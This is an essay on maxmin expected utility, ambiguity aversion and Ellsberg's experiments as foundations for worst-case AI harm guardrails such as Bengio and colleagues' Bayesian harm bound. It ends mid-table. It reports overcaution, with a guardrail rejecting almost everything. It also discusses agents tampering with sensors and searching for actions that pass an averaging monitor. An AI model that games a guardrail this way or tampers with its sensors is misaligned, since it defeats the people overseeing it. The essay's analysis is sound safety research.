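# Maxmin expected utility and ambiguity aversion as foundations for cautious risk bounds

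## Bounding harm over plausible models, and the theory of choice it draws on

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are themselves uncertain. Someone who follows it considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the option for which that value is highest. Economists connect the rule with ambiguity aversion, the common preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. Statisticians and economists have studied such worst-case rules since the 1950s, mostly for use in statistics and finance. AI safety research also includes a rule of nearly the same form, for deciding which actions an AI system may take.

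*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for AI systems, because nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet. The guardrail runs while the system is working and checks each proposed action before the system takes it. The check depends on the probability that the action will cause harm, where harm is an event that either happens or does not. That probability depends on how the world works, and many theories of the world fit the data. The paper assumes that one of these theories is true, but that nobody knows which.

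Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise advisers. Each adviser holds a different theory, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unidentified adviser is right. Averaging the advisers' forecasts of harm amounts to a vote, which can approve an action that is dangerous according to the true theory if the adviser who is right is in the minority. Taking the highest forecast avoids this problem because it is never lower than the correct one.

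If every theory could block an action, however improbable the theory was, the guardrail would never approve anything. So it first drops the theories whose posterior probability has become too low. A theory's posterior probability combines its prior, which is the weight it had before the data came in, with how well it predicted the data. The remaining theories form the plausible set, and the harm bound is the highest probability of harm that any of them gives an action. The guardrail blocks the action if the harm bound is above a chosen harm cutoff C.

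Suppose an AI agent wants to change the settings on a hospital's computer network, and three theories are still plausible. Under the first, which has posterior probability 0.6, the chance of an outage is 0.1 percent. Under the second, which has probability 0.3, it is 1 percent. Under the third, which has probability 0.1, the hospital's aging hardware cannot handle the new settings, and the chance of an outage is 40 percent. The posterior average, which weights each forecast by the probability of its theory, is about 4.4 percent. The harm bound is 40 percent. With C at 5 percent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the change, while one that uses the harm bound blocks it.

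Bengio and colleagues prove that if the plausibility cutoff is low enough, the harm bound is very probably never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The cutoff, κ, is the relative posterior weight that a theory needs to stay in the plausible set (their own letter is α, which decision theorists use for something else). If δ is the small chance of failure one is willing to tolerate, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ when κ is lower than δ times the true theory's prior weight, which must be positive. For example, if the true theory began with a weight of one in a thousand and δ is 5 percent, κ has to be below 0.00005. The result does not require the observations to be independent of one another.

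The reason is that the true theory generated the data. Its posterior probability can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so a low cutoff will rarely exclude it. Nobody can check the condition on κ directly, because it depends on the prior weight of a theory nobody has identified.

Under the guarantee, an action that passes can still do harm with a probability of up to C, and these risks add up over many actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of 25 actions that each have a 10 percent chance of disaster, which leaves a chance of about 93 percent that at least one goes wrong. The proof also allows the bound to be far too high. A simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and in a small simulation a very low κ made the guardrail reject almost everything. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution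 first on their list of open problems.

The maximum seems clearly better than the average in one case, where one theory predicts when harm occurs and a rival predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so data cannot shift weight from one to the other. With a low enough κ, both are very likely to stay in the plausible set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. An average would weaken that warning in proportion to the rival's prior weight.

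### LawZero's design in 2026

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world without having goals of its own and to serve, among other things, as a guardrail on other AI systems. When two theories are equally consistent with all past observations, the design LawZero published in 2026 "averages across both possibilities" instead of taking a maximum over them (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*).

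*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which a single predictor approximates a single Bayesian posterior. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses this predictor to estimate the log-odds of harm with and without the release (the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the system gives no prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance of success, then a 30 percent chance that releasing this number leads to harm, and the system withholds it.

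This design is still cautious in other ways. The threshold is supposed to leave room for estimation errors, and a dangerous reading of an unclear statement raises the estimated risk if the posterior gives that reading some weight. In the hospital example, though, the aging-hardware theory would count only in proportion to its probability of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognizes the hazards that matter. They also assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that cases where abstaining is risky need separate treatment. The same caveat applies to any guardrail that blocks actions, including the worst-case one.

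LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that much remained to be done. The July safety case does not cite the 2024 paper. So a proof and a small simulation currently support the worst-case guardrail, but LawZero is presenting a different design.

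The choice between the two designs is partly an engineering matter, since a maximum over theories is hard to compute, but it is also a question about rational choice, which Bengio and colleagues barely address in their 2024 proposal. They take their question from risk management, citing a textbook on quantitative methods in that field, and their proofs use results about how Bayesian posteriors behave. They cite nothing on ambiguity or axioms of choice. They show that the harm bound probably lies above the true value, but this does not imply that one should act on the bound when a best estimate is available. Someone who has the posterior weights but declines to average with them needs a justification, which requires an account of when worst-case choice is rational and on what assumptions.

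### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state of the world settles everything that matters to the result and that the chooser does not control. An outcome is what the chooser ends up with. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each possible state. For the hospital network, a simple version looks like this:

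| Act | State: the change would cause an outage | State: the change would not cause an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the change | Outage | Faster network |
| Block the change | Network as before | Network as before |

To compare the acts, give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and give each state a probability. The expected utility of an act $f$ is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

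$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Suppose a faster network is worth 1, an unchanged network 0, and an outage −100. At the posterior average of 4.4 percent, allowing the change has an expected utility of about −3.4 and blocking it has 0, so a person who maximizes expected utility would block the change too. If an outage were worth −10 instead, allowing the change would have an expected utility of about +0.5, and that person would allow it.

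Ordinary expected utility already makes one careful when the stakes are high, through the utilities. A worst-case rule adds caution about the probabilities. To relate this rule to the harm bound, suppose every harmful outcome has utility 0 and every harmless one has utility 1. An action's expected utility under a given theory is then one minus its probability of harm, so the theory with the highest probability of harm is also the one with the lowest expected utility. The maxmin rule compares this lowest expected utility across actions, while the guardrail compares the highest probability of harm with a fixed cutoff.

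The probabilities can be calculated in a casino, but not for most choices. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard account of where they come from in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He laid down axioms that a person's preferences among acts should satisfy to be reasonable, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximizing expected utility with one particular probability distribution over the states. The preferences determine that distribution uniquely, and they determine the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. This is called subjective expected utility because the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. If the axioms hold, each event has a single probability, whether the person's evidence is excellent or almost worthless.

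The axiom that matters most for worst-case rules is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. For example, you might be choosing between two caterers for a garden party. If it rains, the party is off and either caterer keeps a $100 deposit, and you prefer the caterer with the better food. Now both announce that they will refund the deposit if it rains. The refund is the same whichever caterer you pick, so only what happens on a dry day can give you a reason to prefer one, and it would be odd to switch.

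Expected utility satisfies the principle because the rainy day adds the same term to both sums, its probability times the utility of what happens then, and equal terms cancel. Maxmin expected utility evaluates each act by its worst distribution in a set, so the terms may not cancel. The worst distribution for one act may give rain a high probability while the worst for the other gives it a low one, and the same rainy-day outcome then gets different weights. A defender of worst-case choice therefore has to explain why rationality does not require the sure-thing principle, at least when probabilities are unknown.

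### Risk and ambiguity

The idea that unknown probabilities differ from known ones is older than Savage's axioms. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. The founder of a new kind of business has no such record. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty.

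John Maynard Keynes made a related point in the same year, in *A Treatise on Probability*. If one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls and another holds them in a proportion you do not know, you might put the probability of drawing white at one half for both, having no reason to favor either color. But you have better grounds for that estimate with the first urn. Keynes called this difference the weight of the evidence. Decision theorists now mostly use "ambiguity" for uncertainty with unknown probabilities and "risk" for uncertainty with known ones. A constant act, whose chances of each outcome are known and the same in every state, carries risk but no ambiguity.

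In Savage's theory, this difference cannot affect choice. If you think white is as likely as black in both of Keynes's urns, you must be indifferent between a bet on white from one and an equal bet on white from the other, however little you know about their contents.

For the hospital network, the choice between averaging the theories and using a worst-case rule depends largely on how far one trusts the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each theory gives a definite chance of an outage, so within a single theory there is only risk. If the weights are as trustworthy as the odds on a roulette wheel, so is the average of 4.4 percent, and there is no ambiguity left to call for a worst-case rule. If they come from a prior chosen because it was convenient to compute, they are more like Keynes's guess of one half for the unknown urn, and it is less obvious that one should average with them. The 2024 guardrail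 also depends on the prior, because the same posterior weights determine which theories are in the plausible set.

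## Ellsberg's choices and whether they are reasonable

Savage's theory does not allow a preference for one bet over another just because its odds are known. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two problems in which most people do have this preference. Much of the case for worst-case rules starts from these problems.

### Two urns and three colors

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red or black, in a ratio you do not know. You win $100 if the ball you draw has the color you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked had no preference between red and black within either urn, but they preferred betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. If these preferences reflected probabilities, both colors would be more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one. That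 is impossible, because the two probabilities add up to one in each urn.

Many people still chose the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls had the color they were betting on, so the preference does more than break ties. Seeing a small sample from the unknown urn that was half red and half black made them only a little less reluctant to bet on it. Knight had discussed the same pair of urns in 1921, and thought that a person who did not know the contents would have to act as if the chances were equal.

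The other problem uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and the four bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer I to II, and IV to III. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let winning have utility 1 and not winning 0. An expected utility maximizer who makes the usual choices must then believe that

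$$\text{(I over II)}\quad r > b$$

$$\text{(IV over III)}\quad b + y > r + y,\ \text{ so }\ b > r$$

which is a contradiction. The proof works for any prize, and does not even use the fact that a third of the balls are red.

The sure-thing principle corresponds to the step where $y$ cancels. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Bets III and IV are the same two bets with the payment on yellow raised to $100 in both. Since the bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, the principle requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. The usual choices are I over II but IV over III, which violates the principle.

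The extra $100 on yellow changes what you know about your chances. Bet IV wins on any of the 60 balls that are not red, so its chance of winning is exactly two thirds, while bet III's could be anything from one third to one. If the states are the possible contents of the urn, bets I and IV are constant acts and the other two are ambiguous. The maxmin rule values each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for bets I to IV, and this accounts for the usual choices. Comparing the worst payoffs would not explain these choices, because every bet can pay nothing.

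One can argue from these choices to a theory of rational caution like this:

1. Many people choose this way.
2. They still want to after someone has explained the conflict with the sure-thing principle.
3. A theory of rational choice should permit what people still want to do after such reflection.

If all of this is true, rationality does not require the sure-thing principle when probabilities are unknown, and a person may reasonably be cautious about the probabilities themselves. To justify a harm bound on this basis, one must also assume that people's caution over a $100 prize extends to harms.

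### Gains, losses and small chances

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but later, proper experiments mostly confirmed his findings for gains. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion in every country when the students stood to gain money, but it was much weaker when they stood to lose it. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey of the field, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world, which seems too strong if it fades when people face losses.

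The results for losses matter most for a harm bound. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested both gains and losses in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, published in a journal in 2018 as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*. They gave each of 501 participants only one kind of bet, so that nobody could compare gains with losses. Each participant started with €20 and picked a color before learning its purpose. They then chose between a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mixture of colors and a bag with a known mixture. Drawing that color from the chosen bag won €20 in some groups and lost €20 in others. In the known bag, the chance of drawing it was 50 percent when there were two colors and 10 percent when there were ten.

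Participants first chose between the bags. They then made nine more choices in which the known bag's chance of winning varied, which showed what known chance they considered equivalent to the unknown bag. Between 63 and 78 percent of participants, depending on the bet, gave answers to these nine choices that were consistent with complete indifference to ambiguity. The last column of the table excludes them.

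| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (without the near-neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% of 72 | 15% of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% of 73 | 65% of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% of 71 | 71% of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% of 73 | 28% of 25 |

Someone who follows the maxmin rule and thinks the unknown mixture could lean either way would avoid the unknown bag in all four rows. In the full sample, people tended to avoid it only in the first row, Ellsberg's own case, and even there the direct choices differed only weakly from an even split (p = 0.076).

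The last row is the closest to a harm cutoff, which usually concerns a small chance of something bad, but its results are hard to interpret. Most participants chose the unknown bag. But among the 25 whose attitude was clearly not neutral, 72 percent avoided it, which agrees with most earlier studies of unlikely losses. About four in five of the others chose the unknown bag, though their later answers suggest that they hardly cared which bag they got. This is some evidence of caution about unlikely losses, but it comes from a small group.

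Kocher and colleagues also included a bet that somewhat resembles the change to the hospital network, with a 90 percent chance of winning €10 and a 10 percent chance of losing €10. For this bet, 58 percent of participants chose the unknown bag. In the nine further choices, the median participant treated the unknown bag's chance of a loss as about 12 percent. In the hospital example, the harm bound raises the estimate from 4.4 percent to 40 percent. People do not ordinarily make an adjustment that large, so ordinary behavior cannot be what justifies it.

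One can object that students who might lose €20 they have just been given are not in the position of someone risking a hospital outage. I think this is right insofar as nobody can infer attitudes to disaster from small stakes, but for the same reason the experiments do not support caution about disasters either.

### Compound lotteries

People who avoid the unknown urn may be reacting to something other than missing probabilities. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) showed 142 people at the University of British Columbia four boxes of ten balls each. They bet on a color in each box and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for the 104 participants in the main experiment and 20 dollars for the 38 in a follow-up.

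| Box | Contents | Average price in the $20 round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red balls and 5 black | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | $6.66 |
| 3 | A ticket drawn from 0 to 10 gives the number of red balls | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | $7.74 |

Boxes 3 and 4 involve no ambiguity. They are compound lotteries, in which one draw determines the box's contents and a second determines the prize. Multiplying out the probabilities gives a one-half chance of winning with either box, the same as with box 1. Economists call this reducing the compound lottery, and someone who does it should name the same price for all three boxes.

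Only 23 of the 142 participants priced the three known boxes equally, and 22 of them gave the unknown box that same price. Among the other 119 participants, 113 priced the unknown box differently from box 1. The standard form of the maxmin rule predicts equal prices for the three known boxes and a lower price for the unknown one, and exactly one participant priced them that way.

If people misprice box 3, where they know every chance, poor arithmetic or a dislike of complicated bets might also explain their choices about box 2, and neither is a reason to adopt a worst-case rule. The hospital example has the same two stages as box 3, with theories in place of tickets. Reducing this compound lottery to a single stage gives the posterior average. If the weights on the theories were as reliable as the tickets, refusing to average would be the same mistake as underpricing box 3.

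Later experiments found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and the reduction of compound lotteries. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral participants failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them still cared about ambiguity, all of them from the more mathematically trained part of the sample. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, tested students and policy makers and found that most reduced compound lotteries with known chances when the numbers were simple. Attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely linked to how people handled a second layer of subjective uncertainty. So some people can do the arithmetic and still treat unknown odds differently, and the argument for rational caution has to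 rest on them.

### Standing by the choices

Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their choices once they had seen that these conflicted with Savage's axioms. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu saw no need to, since they had followed the axioms from the start. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. Several others stood by their violations, including Savage himself, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

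The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a more systematic test in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais in which many people violate the sure-thing principle. Each participant then read an argument against their own choice and chose again. Violating the principle remained the most common response. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

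During the COVID-19 pandemic, 147 people went through the same procedure at the University of Osnabrück, this time for money. They chose between lotteries on 100 numbered tickets, in two pairs. Within each pair, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both lotteries, and only the size of this shared payment differed between the pairs. At first 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, and 61 did after the arguments, but many had changed their minds. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to respecting the principle after reading the argument for it, and 33 of the 87 who had respected it switched to violating it after reading the argument against it. Only 28 people violated it both times, compared with 54 who respected it both times.

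In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck began by asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Eighty-three percent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of those people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 percent changed their choices and 16 percent dropped the rule. Together, these experiments suggest that a minority of people reject the principle on reflection, and that how the experimenter explains it affects the result.

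The lotteries in both recent experiments had known chances, which limits what they can show about ambiguity. The maxmin rule does not allow violations of the sure-thing principle with known chances, because it keeps expected utility for constant acts. But Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, cite their own experimental finding that people who show Allais's pattern, which is a violation with known chances, are significantly more likely to show Ellsberg's. This fits the idea that some people are pessimistic about uncertain prospects in general, whether or not they know the odds.

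### From persistence to rationality

Suppose some people stand by their choices in Ellsberg's problems. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the economists who gave the maxmin rule its axioms, proposed a test of rationality that we can apply to these choices. An action is rational for you if you do not regret it after someone takes you through an analysis of it without giving you new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) adopt this test in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a critique of the whole field. They compare the Ellsberg choices with the conjunction fallacy, where people judge an event less likely than a special case of it and are embarrassed when they see why this is impossible. They think people would be just as embarrassed by the Ellsberg choices if they saw what such preferences lead to in decisions that unfold over time.

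Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not apply the test consistently, though. They note that economics students resist the advice to ignore sunk costs, and say that taking such costs into account is still irrational. If people can resist a good explanation and still be wrong, then standing by the Ellsberg choices does not show that those choices are rational.

The test is also very permissive. A minority of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the unknown urn for both colors, and he thought their reasons might be similar to the majority's, with hope in place of caution. If they have no regrets, their choices pass the test too. By the same reasoning, so would a guardrail that judged each action by the lowest forecast of harm. A defender of the harm bound needs a reason for caution specifically, and it must apply even when the people harmed did not choose the rule.

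Ellsberg offered a reason for these choices. He imagined a cautious person whose best estimate of the probabilities rests on very little information. This person prefers acts whose expected value stays about the same across all the reasonable distributions, because such acts protect against a badly wrong estimate and often sacrifice little expected value if the estimate is right. An advocate of Savage's axioms replies that the estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so the cautious person is counting them twice. Ellsberg answers that how much you trust an estimate is separate from the estimate itself, and that no adjustment of the weights can express that degree of trust.

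This supports something weaker than a pure worst-case rule. Ellsberg thought that looking only at the worst case would ignore real evidence about probabilities, and he wanted the worst case to count for more as confidence in the probability estimate fell. He also pointed out that such caution favors familiar practices over new ones, sometimes even when the familiar ones are very risky. For example, blocking the change to the hospital network keeps the old settings, which may have dangers that people have stopped noticing.

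### Habits from games with an opponent

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of why people make the Ellsberg choices, which they credit to the game theorist Roger Myerson among others. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers you a bet on something you know little about may be able to influence the odds. Being wary of such bets is a good habit, and people carry it into experiments where nobody can influence the odds.

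In the three-color problem, suppose the owner of the urn can choose the mixture of black and yellow after hearing your bet. If you bet on black, the owner puts in no black balls. If you bet on red or yellow, the owner puts in no yellow ones. Your chances of winning bets I to IV are then 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which are the worst-case figures. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would therefore choose I and IV. This does not conflict with Savage's axioms, because the color of the ball now depends partly on your bet, and a state in Savage's sense cannot depend on what you choose.

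Halevy, drawing on earlier work with Vincent Feltkamp, describes another habit that could have the same effect. Suppose you bet on the same color in two draws from the same box, replacing the ball in between. With box 1 you win twice with probability 25 percent and lose twice with probability 25 percent. With box 3 both figures rise to 35 percent, because a favorable or unfavorable mixture affects both draws. The average winnings are equal but the spread is wider, so anyone who dislikes risk has a good reason to prefer box 1. That reason doesn't apply to a single draw, but people may still prefer box 1 out of habit.

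Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that people dislike unknown odds even when nobody could have rigged them. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the experimenters did not know what was in the unknown bag, and participants picked their own colors and could inspect the bag afterwards. People still tended to avoid it when they had an even chance of winning. This rules out a well-founded suspicion of cheating, but a habit of suspicion can persist without good reason. The results for losses are a bigger problem for this explanation. An opponent who can rig a bet would rig it against you whether you stood to win or lose, but people did not avoid the unknown bag when they had an even chance of losing €20.

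Worst-case reasoning is plainly sensible when someone can adjust the odds against you, whether or not that explains the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment. Whether an AI guardrail is in that position depends on where the danger comes from. The guardrail's predictions don't affect the age of the hospital's hardware, but the agent that proposes the changes may be able to try many versions until one passes.

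Suppose the guardrail uses the posterior average with C at 5 percent, and the aging-hardware theory has a weight of 0.1. A change can then pass even if that theory gives it almost a 50 percent chance of causing an outage, as long as the other two theories predict practically no risk. An agent that keeps searching for changes that pass will tend to find ones like this if they are useful to it, even if it intends no harm. The approved actions therefore include a disproportionate number whose danger the average understates.

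A harm bound handles this better, provided the true theory is still in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every action at once, so it holds for whichever action the agent picks. A guardrail that averages forecasts could also account for this by treating the agent's choice of proposal as evidence, but it would need a good model of the agent's goals. If nobody is selecting actions for their chance of approval or tampering with the evidence, the comparison with a rigged urn gives no reason to prefer the highest forecast to the average.

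## Sets of probabilities and the maxmin rule

Ellsberg's cautious person considers all the reasonable distributions instead of settling on one. Decision theorists turn this into a rule by representing the person's beliefs as a set of distributions and specifying how the person should choose given that set.

### Credal sets

A single probability can imply much more knowledge than you have. Halpern (2018) illustrates this in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* with an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Suppose you have no idea how a coin is biased. You might put the probability of heads at one half because you have no reason to favor either side. If you also treat the tosses as independent, you must be more than 99.9 percent sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, a confidence you can't justify when you know nothing about the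 bias. A Bayesian can avoid this conclusion by spreading probability over the possible biases, so that early tosses carry information about later ones. But the Bayesian then has to choose a distribution over biases, with no evidence favoring one distribution over another.

The alternative is to keep every distribution that the evidence allows. For Ellsberg's three-color urn, these distributions give red a probability of 1/3, black a probability $x$ and yellow a probability $2/3 - x$, where $x$ is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. A credal set is closed, meaning it contains its limits, and convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The urn has only 61 possible mixtures, because the number of black balls is a whole number from 0 to 60, but convexity adds all the distributions between them.

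Levi thought that declining to name a probability could reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). He required convexity because he thought someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any compromise between them, and he took the possible compromises to be their weighted averages. But averaging two distributions can remove an independence that both of them share. Suppose you are torn between a 30 percent and a 70 percent chance that a coin lands heads, and you think the tosses are independent either way. Under the even compromise, the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 50 to 58 percent once the first comes up heads, so the tosses are no longer independent.

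The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members' opinions together represent one person's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues also imagined a committee, in which one adviser has the correct theory, but a credal set need not include a correct member. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made "imprecise probabilities" the usual name for the subject, distinguished between not knowing which probability is correct and having indeterminate beliefs.

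### Lower and upper expectations

Given a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, an act $f$ has a lowest and a highest expected utility:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

These are the act's lower and upper expectations. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, they are the event's lower and upper probabilities. An event's upper probability is one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. The harm bound is the upper probability of harm, so a guardrail that keeps it under 2 percent keeps the lower probability of no harm above 98 percent.

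Halpern compares the lower and upper expectations to the bid and ask prices in a stock market. If you value money linearly, the lower is the most you would pay for a bet, and the upper is the least you would accept for taking the other side. For a $100 bet on black from the three-color urn, you would pay nothing, and you would ask for at least $66.67 to take the other side.

The expectation of two bets held together equals the sum of their separate expectations, but their lower expectation can be greater than the sum of their separate lower expectations. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, because there may be no balls of that color. Someone who holds both bets wins on any of the 60 balls that are not red, so the pair has a lower expectation of 2/3. The pair does better because the mixture that is worst for one bet is best for the other.

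A list of lower and upper probabilities leaves out how the probabilities of different events move together. In Halpern's illustration, one bag of 100 marbles has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow ones, while another has exactly as many blue as yellow. Every combination of colors has the same lower and upper probability in both bags. But a bet that wins $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly zero for the second bag and anywhere from −50 to +50 cents for the first. (Halpern's text gives this range as −1 to 1, which is a slip, since neither color can make up more than half the bag.) The lower expectations of all possible bets fully identify a closed, convex set of probabilities, because no two such sets share the same ones.

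Analysts have started to propose pairs of numbers like these for AI risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could all have stars, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. The estimate you might make from the seen sides alone, 1/3, lies between the two. In this case the two numbers are the lower and upper probabilities of a star over all the dice you might have. Lohn warns that they may stop bounding the probability when analysts use them to combine conflicting expert judgments.

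### The maxmin rule

In these terms, the maxmin rule is to choose the act with the highest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its modern form. Applied to the three-color urn, with a win worth 1 and anything else worth 0, it gives these values:

| Bet | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
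| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | All equally bad |
| II: black | 0 | 2/3 | No black balls |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | No yellow balls |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | All equally bad |

The lower expectations match the usual choices and show where the sure-thing principle fails. Adding $100 on yellow turns I into III and II into IV. This raises the lower expectation of II by 2/3, because the worst mixture for II has as many yellow balls as possible. It leaves the lower expectation of I unchanged, because the worst mixture for III has no yellow balls. Someone who used the upper expectations would make the opposite choices, II and III.

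The rule comes from statistics. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, traces the principle of minimizing the maximum risk to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on it culminated in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). A statistician choosing a procedure doesn't know which distribution the data will come from. Wald's minimax criterion is to calculate each procedure's expected loss under every candidate distribution and pick the procedure whose highest expected loss is lowest. If losses are negative utilities, this is the maxmin rule. The book also treats the problem as a zero-sum game between two players, as if nature chose the distribution to maximize the statistician's expected loss.

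In a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald called the criterion reasonable in general when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. The 2024 guardrail does not clearly meet this condition, because it has a prior. Its designers can appeal to Wald only if they think the posterior weights are good enough to exclude theories but not to average over them.

Using a credal set does not require using the maxmin rule, either. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) describes a requirement that an admissible option must maximize expected utility under at least one probability distribution in the set. In Halpern's version of the urn, 30 of 100 marbles are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow. If you may bet on any one color, the maxmin rule selects red, because the chance of drawing red is 30 percent, while the chance of drawing blue or of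 drawing yellow could be as low as 0. But at least one of those two colors must have 35 or more marbles, so red is not the best bet under any distribution in the set, and Levi's requirement excludes it. The maxmin rule still selects red because the chooser doesn't know which of the other colors is the better bet.

### From stakes to a harm cutoff

A harm cutoff can be derived from the maxmin rule if one knows what is at stake. Suppose that allowing an action is worth $b$ if it does no harm and $-L$ if it does, and that blocking it is worth 0 whatever happens. Under a model that gives harm a probability of $p$, allowing the action has an expected utility of

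$$(1-p)\,b - pL = b - p\,(b+L)$$

This falls as $p$ rises, so the worst model is the one with the highest probability of harm. Call that probability $\bar{p}$. The maxmin rule allows the action when its lowest expected utility is at least 0, which happens exactly when

$$\bar{p} \le \frac{b}{b+L}$$

The right-hand side is the harm cutoff C. With $b = 1$ and $L = 49$, C is 1/50, or 0.02.

Someone who maximizes expected utility using the posterior average would derive the same cutoff, C, and compare that average with it. C therefore depends only on how bad the harm is relative to the benefit. Caution about unknown probabilities enters only through the choice of which probability to compare with C.

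By the same formula, a designer who uses one cutoff for every action assumes that the ratio of harm to benefit never changes. A C of 0.02 treats harm as 49 times as bad as the benefit is good. If an action were worth 10 instead of 1 and the harm stayed the same, the maxmin rule would accept a probability of harm of up to 10/59, or about 17 percent. A guardrail with C fixed at 0.02 would block that action even if the probability of harm were only 3 percent. The bandit simulation by Bengio and colleagues also keeps C fixed, however large the expected reward is.

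A more detailed version of the hospital example has four models of what the new network settings would do, with $b = 1$ and $L = 49$.

| Model | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if allowed | Expected utility of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
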